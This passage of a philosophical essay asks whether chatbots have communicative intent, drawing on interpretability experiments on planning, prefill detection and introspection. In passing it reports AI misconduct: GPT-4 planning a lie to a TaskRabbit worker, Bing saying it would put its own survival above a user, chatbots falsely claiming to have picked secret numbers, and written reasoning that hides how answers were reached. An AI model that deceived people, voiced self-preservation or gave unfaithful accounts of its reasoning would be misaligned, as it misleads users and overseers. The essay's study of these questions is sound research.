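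Another difficulty is that the meaning of "wants" depends on what we apply it to. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best tool for explaining language models, though it wouldn't help explain a hammer. A reader commented that we can say a thermostat wants to keep the room warm without expecting it to make long-term plans, because in practice we have one intentional stance for thermostats and another for people. We are still learning what to expect from chatbots. If we borrow our expectations from people, we may assume without evidence that a chatbot has the usual human reasons for speaking.

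Ned Block's imaginary machine is a different kind of counterexample. It looks up each reply in a list that people wrote in advance. If the list is good enough, the intentional stance will predict the machine's replies as well as it predicts Bob's. By Dennett's standard, the machine would then seem to want to tell Alice things. A defender of Dennett could accept this, or say that the pattern is real but belongs to the people who wrote the list.

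Actual models are unlikely to be like Block's machine. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello-GPT did just as well in games whose opening move had been left out of its training data. But this reply depends on knowing what was in the training data, so it relies on more than the system's behaviour.

Odd prompts cause more trouble in practice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but warns that changing the context can easily change a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A researcher who tests whether a model lies by describing a situation where lying would be advantageous may just see it play the role of a liar. Dennett's account allows for some wrong predictions, as it does for errors in the printed bars. But if we could predict a model only by knowing the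 exact wording of every prompt, attributing aims to it would do little to simplify our predictions, and by Dennett's test there would be no real pattern.

Two different attributions can also predict equally well. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires that differ but mostly agree, and that both are reliable over the long run. Brown's account predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones's predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this among the errors he expected to make, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of pattern is too weak and indeterminate for the use Dennett makes of it.

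The dispute about chatbots may be a case of this kind. As long as a chatbot only converses, "it wants to inform Alice" and "it wants to write what a cooperative speaker would write" may predict the same replies. If neither description is clearly simpler, on Dennett's view there is no fact about which aim the chatbot has. That would rule out both Frankish's claim that the chatbot is only playing a game and his opponents' claim that it means to tell Alice something. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact has to look for it in how the network produces its words.

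## Whose intent it would be: the model, the character it plays, or the people behind it

Before looking inside a network for an intention to tell Alice something, we need to know what would have that intention. Bob says "Burundi" because he believes Burundi is south of Rwanda and wants Alice to know it. The belief, the wish and the words must all belong to the same speaker. If Bob had only the belief and his sister had only the wish to inform Alice, neither would intend to tell her anything about Burundi. Alice also needs to know whose intention it is, because Grice's clauses require her to recognise what the speaker intends, and because she has to know whom to ask if the answer is wrong or unclear.

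The intent behind a chatbot's reply could belong to at least five candidates: the network, the single running conversation, the assistant character, the people who wrote the training text, or the company that built the system. The company certainly has intentions, but it knows nothing about the particular user asking the question. The running conversation contains the user's question but may have no intentions. We would naturally describe the character as wanting to help the user, but it may be fictional, like Hamlet.

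### How a network can represent an author's intent

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a network trained only on text can learn about the intentions of the people who wrote it. In his account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms a communicative intention that suits them, and produces an utterance that expresses it. The training data contains only the utterances. But if a text starts to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, for example, a network will predict the rest better if it can infer what else such an author would believe.

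Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is an unsigned list of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it generate more. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's initial activations to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

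He claims that real language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. He also claims that these representations affect what the models write next, so they are related to the text as a speaker's intentions are to her words.

Andreas's main example for intentions comes from Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Andreas takes the unit to represent the reviewer's intention to express an attitude. But it could represent only how positive the text is, and not an intention to tell a reader anything. The experiment can't separate the two, because people who write glowing reviews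 usually mean to praise the product.

Andreas asks whether the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent with communicative intent and answers "Clearly not", because its articles contradict one another. It can act like a particular author only within a single article. A person normally has something to say before starting to write, whereas the network starts with no particular author, and the first words, drawn at random, narrow down who the author could be.

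### The novelist and the actor

A novelist who writes a blackmail letter for her villain has a detailed idea of what he intends, and this idea determines her words. But she is trying to finish a novel, not to blackmail anyone. If she intended blackmail, she would also do other things to carry it out, such as posting the letter and waiting for the money. So a representation of an intention can steer a text as Andreas describes without being the writer's own intention.

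Actors are a closer comparison, because they speak to people. An actor playing Iago doesn't deceive the actor playing Othello, who has read the play. But suppose a visitor to a railway museum asks a man hired to play a Victorian stationmaster when the next train leaves. If he says "three o'clock, madam", he stays in character and also tells her when the train leaves. She isn't part of the performance and will rely on his answer. Alice is in the same position when she asks a chatbot about Rwanda, so showing that the chatbot is playing a character doesn't by itself show that nobody is telling her anything.

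The stationmaster's intention is easy to locate, however, because a man is wearing the costume. People disagree about whether a chatbot has anything corresponding to that man.

### Role play and twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer playing the assistant in a script hidden from the user. When the user asks for the capital of France, the chatbot stays in character by answering "Paris". This comparison lets us speak of what the character believes and wants without attributing beliefs or desires to the network.

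Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison with an actor is misleading in one way, because an actor usually studies a single part in advance, while a network is more like an improviser. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the network maintains a probability distribution over them, which they call a "superposition". Each new sentence rules out some of the characters.

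They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot may agree to think of an object, but they argue that it doesn't settle on one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. To check this, the user can give up, ask what the object was, and then regenerate the chatbot's last reply. Sometimes it names a different object that fits all the same answers, which couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start. They argue that the chatbot never settles on a character either.

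Recent tests confirm what they said about the object. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When they later asked for its choice, it spread its probabilities across all ten. When they instead added a line to the context giving its secret choice as number 8, it put about 99.9% of the probability on 8. The model could keep to a choice written in its context, but it hadn't made one when told to.

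In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof about systems whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. If two words still fit everything such a system has said in a game of hangman, its next reply will have the same probabilities whichever word is supposed to be the secret. But some guesses require different replies for the two words, so the system can't be sure of replying correctly for both. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. It would not apply to a network that always arrived at the same word from the same opening, so the result still needs testing.

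To test whether a model had really chosen a secret word, Baldelli and colleagues copied its game at a chosen point. They asked for the secret word in one copy, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. A player who had chosen a word would say yes only to that word. Ordinary chat models of every size failed, and the researchers also documented failures in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Systems that kept private notes or all of their hidden reasoning did much better.

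The problem persisted in November 2026, when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games with ChatGPT's voice mode for *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026). In each game, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a five-digit number, then first contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten. Some newer systems retain their hidden reasoning between turns, so they can keep a secret if they write it there.

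These results are good evidence that a chatbot's reports of its own mental states can be false, since it said it had chosen a number when it hadn't. They are weaker evidence about communicative intent. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a web application that lets students try the experiment, compares the experiment to physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game. In Wheeler's version, the people answering have secretly agreed not to choose an object and only have to keep their answers consistent, but each still means to tell the guesser yes or no.

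A secret must also last from one turn to the next without appearing in the text, whereas an intention to tell Alice about Burundi could begin and end within a single reply. The comparison between the object and the character is weaker for current assistants. The object isn't recorded anywhere, but the system prompt, earlier replies and post-training help determine the character. If Alice regenerated her answer fifty times, she would probably get the same polite assistant each time. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to pretrained models and said it was unclear how it applied to post-trained ones.

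### Whether the intent disappears or moves

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that there is no literal intent, because the network has no goals, not even simulated ones, and a character only appears to have them. In their view, a chatbot has no true voice behind its characters, so it is "role-play all the way down". Shanahan later described the role-play framing as a way to use human terms for these systems "with a degree of impunity".

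But ordinary role play requires someone who is pretending. If nobody is, it's unclear what distinguishes playing an informative assistant from being one. In an example from the 2023 paper, a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. The customers could lose real money, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role play has real effects, the distinction between playing an agent that acts on its own behalf and being one begins to look "a little moot".

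Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, attribute the intent to the character. They start with a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which players speak for invented characters. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will say from what she wants, such as order at court, so by Dennett's standard she seems to have a mind. Keeling and Street deny that she does, because Roberta's mind explains everything the Queen's mind would explain, and more. If the Queen does something wildly out of character, Callum will stop the game and talk to Roberta about the rules.

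They argue that a chatbot's character has no performer behind it, partly because several copies of a network, or even several different networks, may contribute to one conversation. They also cite evidence that outside the dialogue format, post-trained networks produce text that can't be understood as the work of someone with aims. Since no performer's psychology explains what the character says, they think the simplest account has two minds, the user's and the character's.

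In their view, the character is also more than something the user imagines, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines is his friend. If two people disagree about what a chatbot will say next, its reply can show which of them is right, but nothing could settle the same disagreement about Wilson.

Keeling and Street offer this only as a plausible case for anyone who accepts Dennett's standard. A network's behavior on unusual input is also weak evidence about what happens in a conversation. But they show that the role-play account doesn't by itself rule out intent. If there is no performer, either the character's intent is the only one in the system or there is none, and we can't tell which just by calling it role play.

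### What we talk to when we talk to a chatbot

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers argues that a user is talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, tied to the memory of one conversation. He rejects the network as a candidate because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects the hardware, because different data centres may process different turns of a conversation and each machine serves many users at once. He therefore identifies the quasi-agent with the *thread*, which continues as long as each step takes over the conversation from the one before. According to the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, he compares this to an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on machines around the world.

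A thread can pass from one network to another, but an intention may be lost in the switch. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of Claude writing a line to rhyme with "grab it" and representing the word "rabbit" before it starts the line. If a different network took over after the words "His hunger", it would have to read the text afresh and might end the line with "habit". The thread would continue without the plan behind its first words. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that there would be two minds, each belonging to a *virtual instance*, which is one network's part in one conversation.

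The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even this goes too far, because only a transcript links one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network also draws on activations from earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, 64,000 separate channels carry such information to the 101st token. But Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that those activations can be recalculated from the text and the weights, so Birch is right that no independent memory passes between steps. A lasting aim is still possible, because the same text and weights could produce the same aim again at each step.

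In *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a test of prediction much like Dennett's. As Beckmann and Butlin explain it, running instances of a model pass this test. An instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has any goals that the prompt gives it. On this view, a chatbot could straightforwardly intend to tell Alice the truth. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change while it reasons about a case, so an instance may believe something that the network in general doesn't. This gives some support to attributing intent to instances.

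Some conversations are hard for Goldstein and Lederman to explain. If a user keeps asking a chatbot about its inner experience, the chatbot may gradually turn into a character, which Chalmers calls Aura, that says it is conscious. Aura has different desires from the assistant, and the user may never have asked for them. Beckmann and Butlin therefore argue that *personas*, stable characters with their own mechanisms in the network, should also count as possible holders of intent.

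In a small experiment, researchers started with a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had taken on a character called Aura. They left the text unchanged but shifted the activations stored for the model's own turns towards the assistant character. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one always called itself a "language model".

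This leads them to two further candidates. The first is a persona within a single conversation, so when the assistant turns into Aura, a new mind replaces the old one. But Aura would begin with access to everything the assistant had believed and intended. If the assistant had promised to find Alice a map, Aura would know about the promise without having made it. The second candidate is a persona across all of a network's conversations. But those conversations share no memories, so one mind could be telling Alice one thing and another user the opposite, with no way to notice.

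The candidates differ over when one speaker gives way to another:

| What happens | Thread | Virtual instance | Persona in one conversation | Persona across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different network takes over | Same speaker | New speaker | New speaker | New speaker |
| The assistant turns into Aura | Same speaker | Same speaker | New speaker | New speaker |
| Alice opens a new chat with the assistant | New speaker | New speaker | New speaker | Same speaker |

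None of these things happens while a chatbot answers one question about Burundi, so it makes little difference there which view is right. It matters more for promises and for tasks that last for days.

In another of Beckmann and Butlin's experiments, the activations that normally marked Qwen's persona seemed to track the user instead while Qwen was reading the user's words. On one reading, "the persona speaks but the model listens", so even with a single question, one thing would take in what Alice asked and another would answer it. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the view that the persona persists because the network is ready to return to it. The experiment covered only one model and one conversation, and they call it preliminary.

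### The people behind the words

The people who wrote the training text had communicative intentions. An encyclopedia author who wrote that Burundi borders Rwanda, for example, meant to inform her readers. If a program copied out her sentence for Alice, the author could be said to have told Alice this, just as she tells readers in a library. But a chatbot's reply usually depends on a huge number of texts and copies none of them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text can inherit its meaning from human writing. That would explain what the reply means, but it wouldn't show that any of those writers meant to tell Alice anything.

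The company is a stronger candidate. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler (2025) argues that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant answers. Wheeler shares a first name and an email account with his son, and both get messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message is about one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler attributes this to the general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers, and of the customer who filled in the form. Similarly, he holds that his thermostat displays a truth when it shows the right temperature, because somebody designed it to.

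Wheeler's argument is about meaning, but it extends easily to communicative intent when a person has written the words. Suppose a company's program detects a request for help with making a weapon and displays a fixed sentence saying that the service can't assist. An employee wrote that sentence so that readers would believe it and stop asking, partly because they recognised that the company was telling them so. The employee's intention satisfies Grice's three clauses. The employee doesn't need to know who will read the sentence, just as someone who writes a "No swimming" sign doesn't need to know who will visit the lake.

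An unexpected reply is harder to attribute to the company. Shanahan and colleagues recall that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Microsoft surely didn't mean to tell him that. The same problem arises when a chatbot works perfectly, so dismissing this reply as a malfunction wouldn't solve it.

Suppose Alice pastes in her tenancy agreement and asks who has to pay for a new boiler, and the chatbot correctly points out that clause 4 conflicts with clause 9. Nobody at the company has read the agreement or has any belief about it. The company does intend its users to get correct answers, but only in the general way that a school intends its pupils to learn chemistry. It is the teacher who tells a particular girl that she has balanced an equation wrongly. A thermostat's display can be attributed to its designers' intent because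 they decided in advance what it would show at each temperature, but nobody decided in advance what the chatbot would say about clause 4. If anything meant Alice to notice the conflict, it was the system that read her agreement and produced the reply.

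## Whether a model settles what to say before it says it

By the time Bob says "I think it's", he has probably settled on "Burundi". His state of mind has four features that make it natural to call it an aim. It forms before he says "Burundi", and it causes him to say it. It shapes the words leading up to "Burundi", which is why he says "it's" rather than "they're". It also gives him a standard for judging the result, so if he hears himself say "Brunei", he knows he has misspoken. If the system that read Alice's tenancy agreement meant to tell her about clause 4, something in the system should have worked in a similar way.

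A network could settle what to say before it says it. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it can use what it has already computed for earlier tokens. The activations at one token might therefore contain information about a word that will appear ten tokens later, and the network could use that information as it writes. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to examine the activations and change them to see what difference they make. They can't rely on asking the chatbot, since a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has chosen an object when it hasn't.

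### Why finding a future word in the activations is not enough

Many studies train a small program called a probe to predict, from the activations at one token, which word the model will write later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a successful prediction is not evidence of a plan. Suppose a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could tell from the activations at "2" that "10" is coming, but the model needs no plan to count in twos. Probes can also pick up information that a network contains but never uses.

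Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Suppose the model has read n tokens. It is planning a word or concept t if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to output earlier words that make t fit.

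Given "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the representation probably doesn't affect the word in between, "is", which the model can predict without knowing the capital. The same is true of the "is" in "The country to the south of Rwanda is Burundi". Alice's question is therefore a poor test of planning, because a system could answer it perfectly by looking up the name only when it needed to write it.

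### From "accountant" back to "an"

A better test uses a sentence in which an earlier word depends on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models beginnings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and to get "an" right, the model has to factor in a word it hasn't written yet.

To see how the models did this, they used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into features. Most features are zero on a given input, and each ideally stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These features activated others that favour "an", and the model wrote "an". Since "accountant" comes two positions after "is", k is 2 here, the shortest plan the definition allows.

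Hanna and Ameisen then changed the planning features. Setting them to zero on sentences that a model had completed correctly made it less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five on sentences it had got wrong made it much more likely to write "an", while multiplying randomly chosen features gave no such improvement. Sentences that needed "a" hardly changed either way, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

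There are less interesting explanations for this. The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often appear together. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, leaving only this direct route, the effect became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. However, the models showed similar planning with "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a number that comes later, and a model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word.

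The results depended heavily on size:

| Parameters | Does it write "an" when it should? | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.7 billion | Never; it always writes "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 to 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often with size | Far fewer active when it fails than when it succeeds |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active in either case |

Some of the smaller models could work out how many dogs remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the number in time to choose "is".

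### Where the rhyme comes from

To choose "an", a model has to plan only the word after it, but rhyming couplets allow longer plans. The example of Claude rhyming "rabbit" with "grab it" comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. When they changed the model's early representation of "rabbit", both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it changed, so this plan met both conditions across a whole line.

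The Qwen-3 models did less well. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a rhyme from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that even the best of them rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered line was no better preparation for that rhyme than the original. The models seem to start the line with little information about how it will end, and retrieve the rhyme from earlier text only as the end approaches.

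Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models represent the coming rhyme. They tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. If a model plans the second line before writing it, the line break is the natural place for the plan. Probes could predict the rhyme from the activations there, and they did better in larger models. But in ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

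Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. Given a first line ending in "fright", a model might end the next line with "night". They ran the model on a different first line with a different rhyme, copied its activations at the line break into the original run, and checked whether the second line switched to the other rhyme. It switched up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and almost never in the other models they tested. Copying the activations at the last word of the first line did switch the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, whichever layer the activations came from. So these two models represented the rhyme at the line break but continued to take it from "fright" itself.

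*Where's the Plan?* illustrates well why probes aren't enough, but it doesn't show that the other models never plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering activations at the last word of the first line could push every model it tested towards a different rhyme, and that altering them at the line break could do so for some. In question answering, pushing a model towards a noun such as "eye" also changed the article before it in all 23 models. The disagreement is mostly about where the information is and how far ahead it has an effect.

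Whether a model chooses particular words in advance also matters less for intent than it may seem. A person can decide to write a rhyming couplet without knowing which word will end it. Bob can already intend to tell Alice which country it is when he says "It's, er…", and only then remember the name. Similarly, a model that selects its rhyming word late may have settled on rhyming much earlier, and experiments that track particular words would miss this.

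### Disowning "bread"

Bob's aim also lets him recognise a slip. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey tested whether a model has anything similar by putting a word in its mouth. The experiment used *prefill*, text that somebody else places in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. It went as follows:

1. Lindsey showed a Claude model an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and told it to say at once what word it thought of.
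2. He filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. He asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Typically, the model said it was an accident.
4. He repeated the exchange, but this time he added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the planted word. Now the model often said that it had meant to say "bread".

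To get the pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for a hundred other words. The conversation text was the same in both versions, so the altered activations must have made the model change its answer. Apparently the model was checking the word against something it had computed earlier.

Two controls support this reading. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just confused by the interference. Adding the bread pattern later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, didn't have that effect either, so the pattern had to be there before the word, as an intention would be.

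Lindsey tested nine released Claude models on 50 combinations of sentence and planted word, and measured how often each model called the word an accident. Injecting a representation of the word into the model's earlier activations reduced this rate most in Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and less in many of the others. The injection worked only within a limited range of layers, and worked best slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey tried only one or a few wordings of each test, and he calls the abilities he found "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

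The model may be checking the word against only a prediction. Lindsey suggests that it measures how likely the word was, given its earlier activations, and he puts "intentions" in quotation marks for this reason. Predicting an action isn't the same as intending it, since Bob may know that he is about to sneeze without intending to. But Bob's prediction doesn't cause the sneeze, whereas a chatbot's predictions for its own turn determine what it writes. A state that selects the word and later serves as the standard for judging it has two of the functions of Bob's intention, even if the network first acquired it by learning to predict text.

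A model can also recognise planted text without consulting any earlier aim. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as independent games and blockbusters, then planted text arguing for the option they didn't prefer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35% of these passages as not its own, depending on where they were planted, and never denied writing text that was its own. Under the strongest prompting they tried, it identified 95% of planted reasoning. But it relied partly on style. In another test, it cited hidden formatting tags the testing software had added to the messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. In a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the earlier turns, including most of its own successful work.

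A model's statement that it did or didn't mean something is weak evidence on its own. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten open models claimed planted replies as intended 25.3% of the time on average. When the models disowned such replies, their doing so was largely tied to their training to refuse harmful requests. Lindsey's result is better evidence because he changed the supposed intention and kept the text the same.

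### Overwriting what the model has stored

In a related experiment, G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared the post-trained and pretrained versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They first had each version answer open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", 50 times each. The post-trained model kept returning to a few topics, while the pretrained model's answers varied much more.

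They describe this as committing to a topic before the first word. But a model that nearly always picks the same food is predictable in much the same way as one that counts in twos, and that isn't enough to show a plan. Their next test is more informative. They started the model's answer for it with words on a topic of their own choosing, such as "Haggis is", and measured how uncertain it was about the tokens that followed. Their measure is *entropy*,

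H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over every possible next token. H is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The post-trained model was more uncertain when "Haggis is" followed the open request than when it followed a request to describe haggis. The pretrained model showed the reverse, perhaps because for it the opening words just narrowed down a very open question.

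When reading finished text, the post-trained model had lower entropy on its own replies than on other models' replies to the same questions. The pretrained model showed almost no difference on the same texts. G. and Lindsey found that the difference grew with model size and was close to absent in post-trained models with about 2 billion parameters. In another model, OLMo-3, it appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good replies. This is evidence against Shanahan's view that post-training changes rather little, because a post-trained network seems to treat some text as its own, at least to some extent, while a pretrained one doesn't seem to.

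For the main experiment, G. and Lindsey told the post-trained model there was a 50% chance that somebody else had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer and then judge whether somebody else had written the start. As a network reads a message, it stores numbers for each token and can use them later. G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers stored for the open request with those for a request of the same length about a particular topic. They did this in two situations.

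In one case, the model had written about a food of its own choice, and it correctly judged that nobody had interfered. After the researchers replaced the stored numbers with those for the haggis request, it wrongly judged that its answer had been started for it. They produced such false alarms in all eight subject areas they tried, from foods to philosophers, though the timing of the change sometimes mattered.

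In the other, the researchers really had started the answer. The model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five areas where it could reliably detect short openings they had written. After they overwrote the stored numbers to match the planted topic, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The change worked even if they made it after the model had finished answering, just before it began to assess the answer. By then the answer was fixed, as were the activations the model had computed while writing it, so the model must have used those stored activations to make its judgement. G. and Lindsey also showed that the judgement wasn't based on a general sense of how surprising the text was. The verdict stayed the same when they applied only the part of the change that affected the directions they had found for surprise and entropy,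 but it reversed when they applied only the rest.

They interpret the stored numbers as the model's intent. There is a simpler reading, because those numbers also encode what the user asked. If they now encode a request to describe haggis instead of the original open request, an answer about pizza will look out of place. The model may be comparing its answer with the question rather than with an earlier choice. Lindsey's bread experiment is less open to this objection, since the request stayed the same. He also checked that models could still copy out the sentence correctly while he altered their activations, so the treatment hadn't simply put bread into the text they were reading. In the Llama experiment, an open model made a similar comparison, but only when asked.

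### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Most critics of this research have focused on another of Lindsey's experiments. He told a model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected thought and named its subject in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one when none had been injected.

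In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often reported an injection without correctly naming the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time but never named the right concept more than 13.9% of the time. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Correct names tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began to answer, it named the right concept less often but reported the injection about as often as before. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do detect a disturbance but have to identify its content by other means.

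An intention must have content, since Bob intends to say "Burundi" and not just something. If models could detect only that something was odd, they would have no standard for judging a particular word. But this criticism doesn't apply to the bread experiment, where the model accepted "bread" when the injected concept was bread and not when it was something else. Its acceptance of the word depended on the content of the injected concept, whether or not it could have reported that content if asked.

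Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a more basic problem in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked whether it had noticed an injected thought, the model appeared to be right up to 97% of the time. But the injection also made it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift towards "yes" was nearly identical for both kinds of question, so there was no sign that the model had noticed anything. Lindsey had run the same check on Opus 4.1 and found no such shift. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards "yes" in their large models. Even at one of the better settings, however, Qwen agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

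If a similar bias explained why a model says it meant to say "bread", injecting an unrelated word should have had the same effect, but it didn't. Hahami and colleagues also found that their small model could do better on a question where a bias towards "yes" wouldn't help. When asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

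Some critics accept that models detect these changes but question whether this is introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes representing one's own states from merely detecting and reporting irregularities. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), models can't reliably tell a change in their activations from a change in the text they were given, which favours the second description. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and isn't just a direct translation of the change into an answer.

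The outcome of this argument matters little to whether models have communicative intent, because having an aim is different from knowing that one has it. A pianist who hits a wrong note may wince before she has thought about what she meant to play, and her wince still shows that she meant to play something else. A network that registers a mismatch between a word and an earlier state could have an aim in this sense without representing that it has one. The critics do undermine the use of a chatbot's testimony to find out what its aims are.

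### What written reasoning shows

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer. If an aim appeared there, researchers could read it without searching the activations. The best-known early example, from 2023, is GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker, which the model planned in its private reasoning. To show that the lie depended on the written plan, researchers would have had to run the model again with the plan removed or changed.

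Later findings are mixed. Lindsey describes a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different considerations. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Hanna and Ameisen cite work from the same year in which researchers read models' reasoning and caught them pursuing hidden goals. They also cite examples from Claude in which the written steps didn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because it was already planning for a particular answer as it wrote them.

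The planted-word experiments supply two more cases from 2026. When Claude accepted "bread" as its own, it invented an explanation for why the word had come to mind, though the real cause was Lindsey's injection. It then backed away from the explanation because it sounded so odd. In another transcript, the Llama model correctly judged that somebody else had started its answer, explaining that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic" than usual. The prompt had told it to look for changes of style. Yet in the main experiment, overwriting the stored request reversed such verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so the verdicts can't have depended on style alone.

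Written reasoning is evidence of an aim only if changing the reasoning would change what the model goes on to do. Reasoning that has this effect can itself serve as a plan, and it can last much longer than a pattern of activations because the program supplies the text again at every step. But a model may also follow reasoning that someone else planted, just as a shopper can follow a list someone else wrote, so the text alone doesn't show whose aim it is.

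### Aims for words and aims for results

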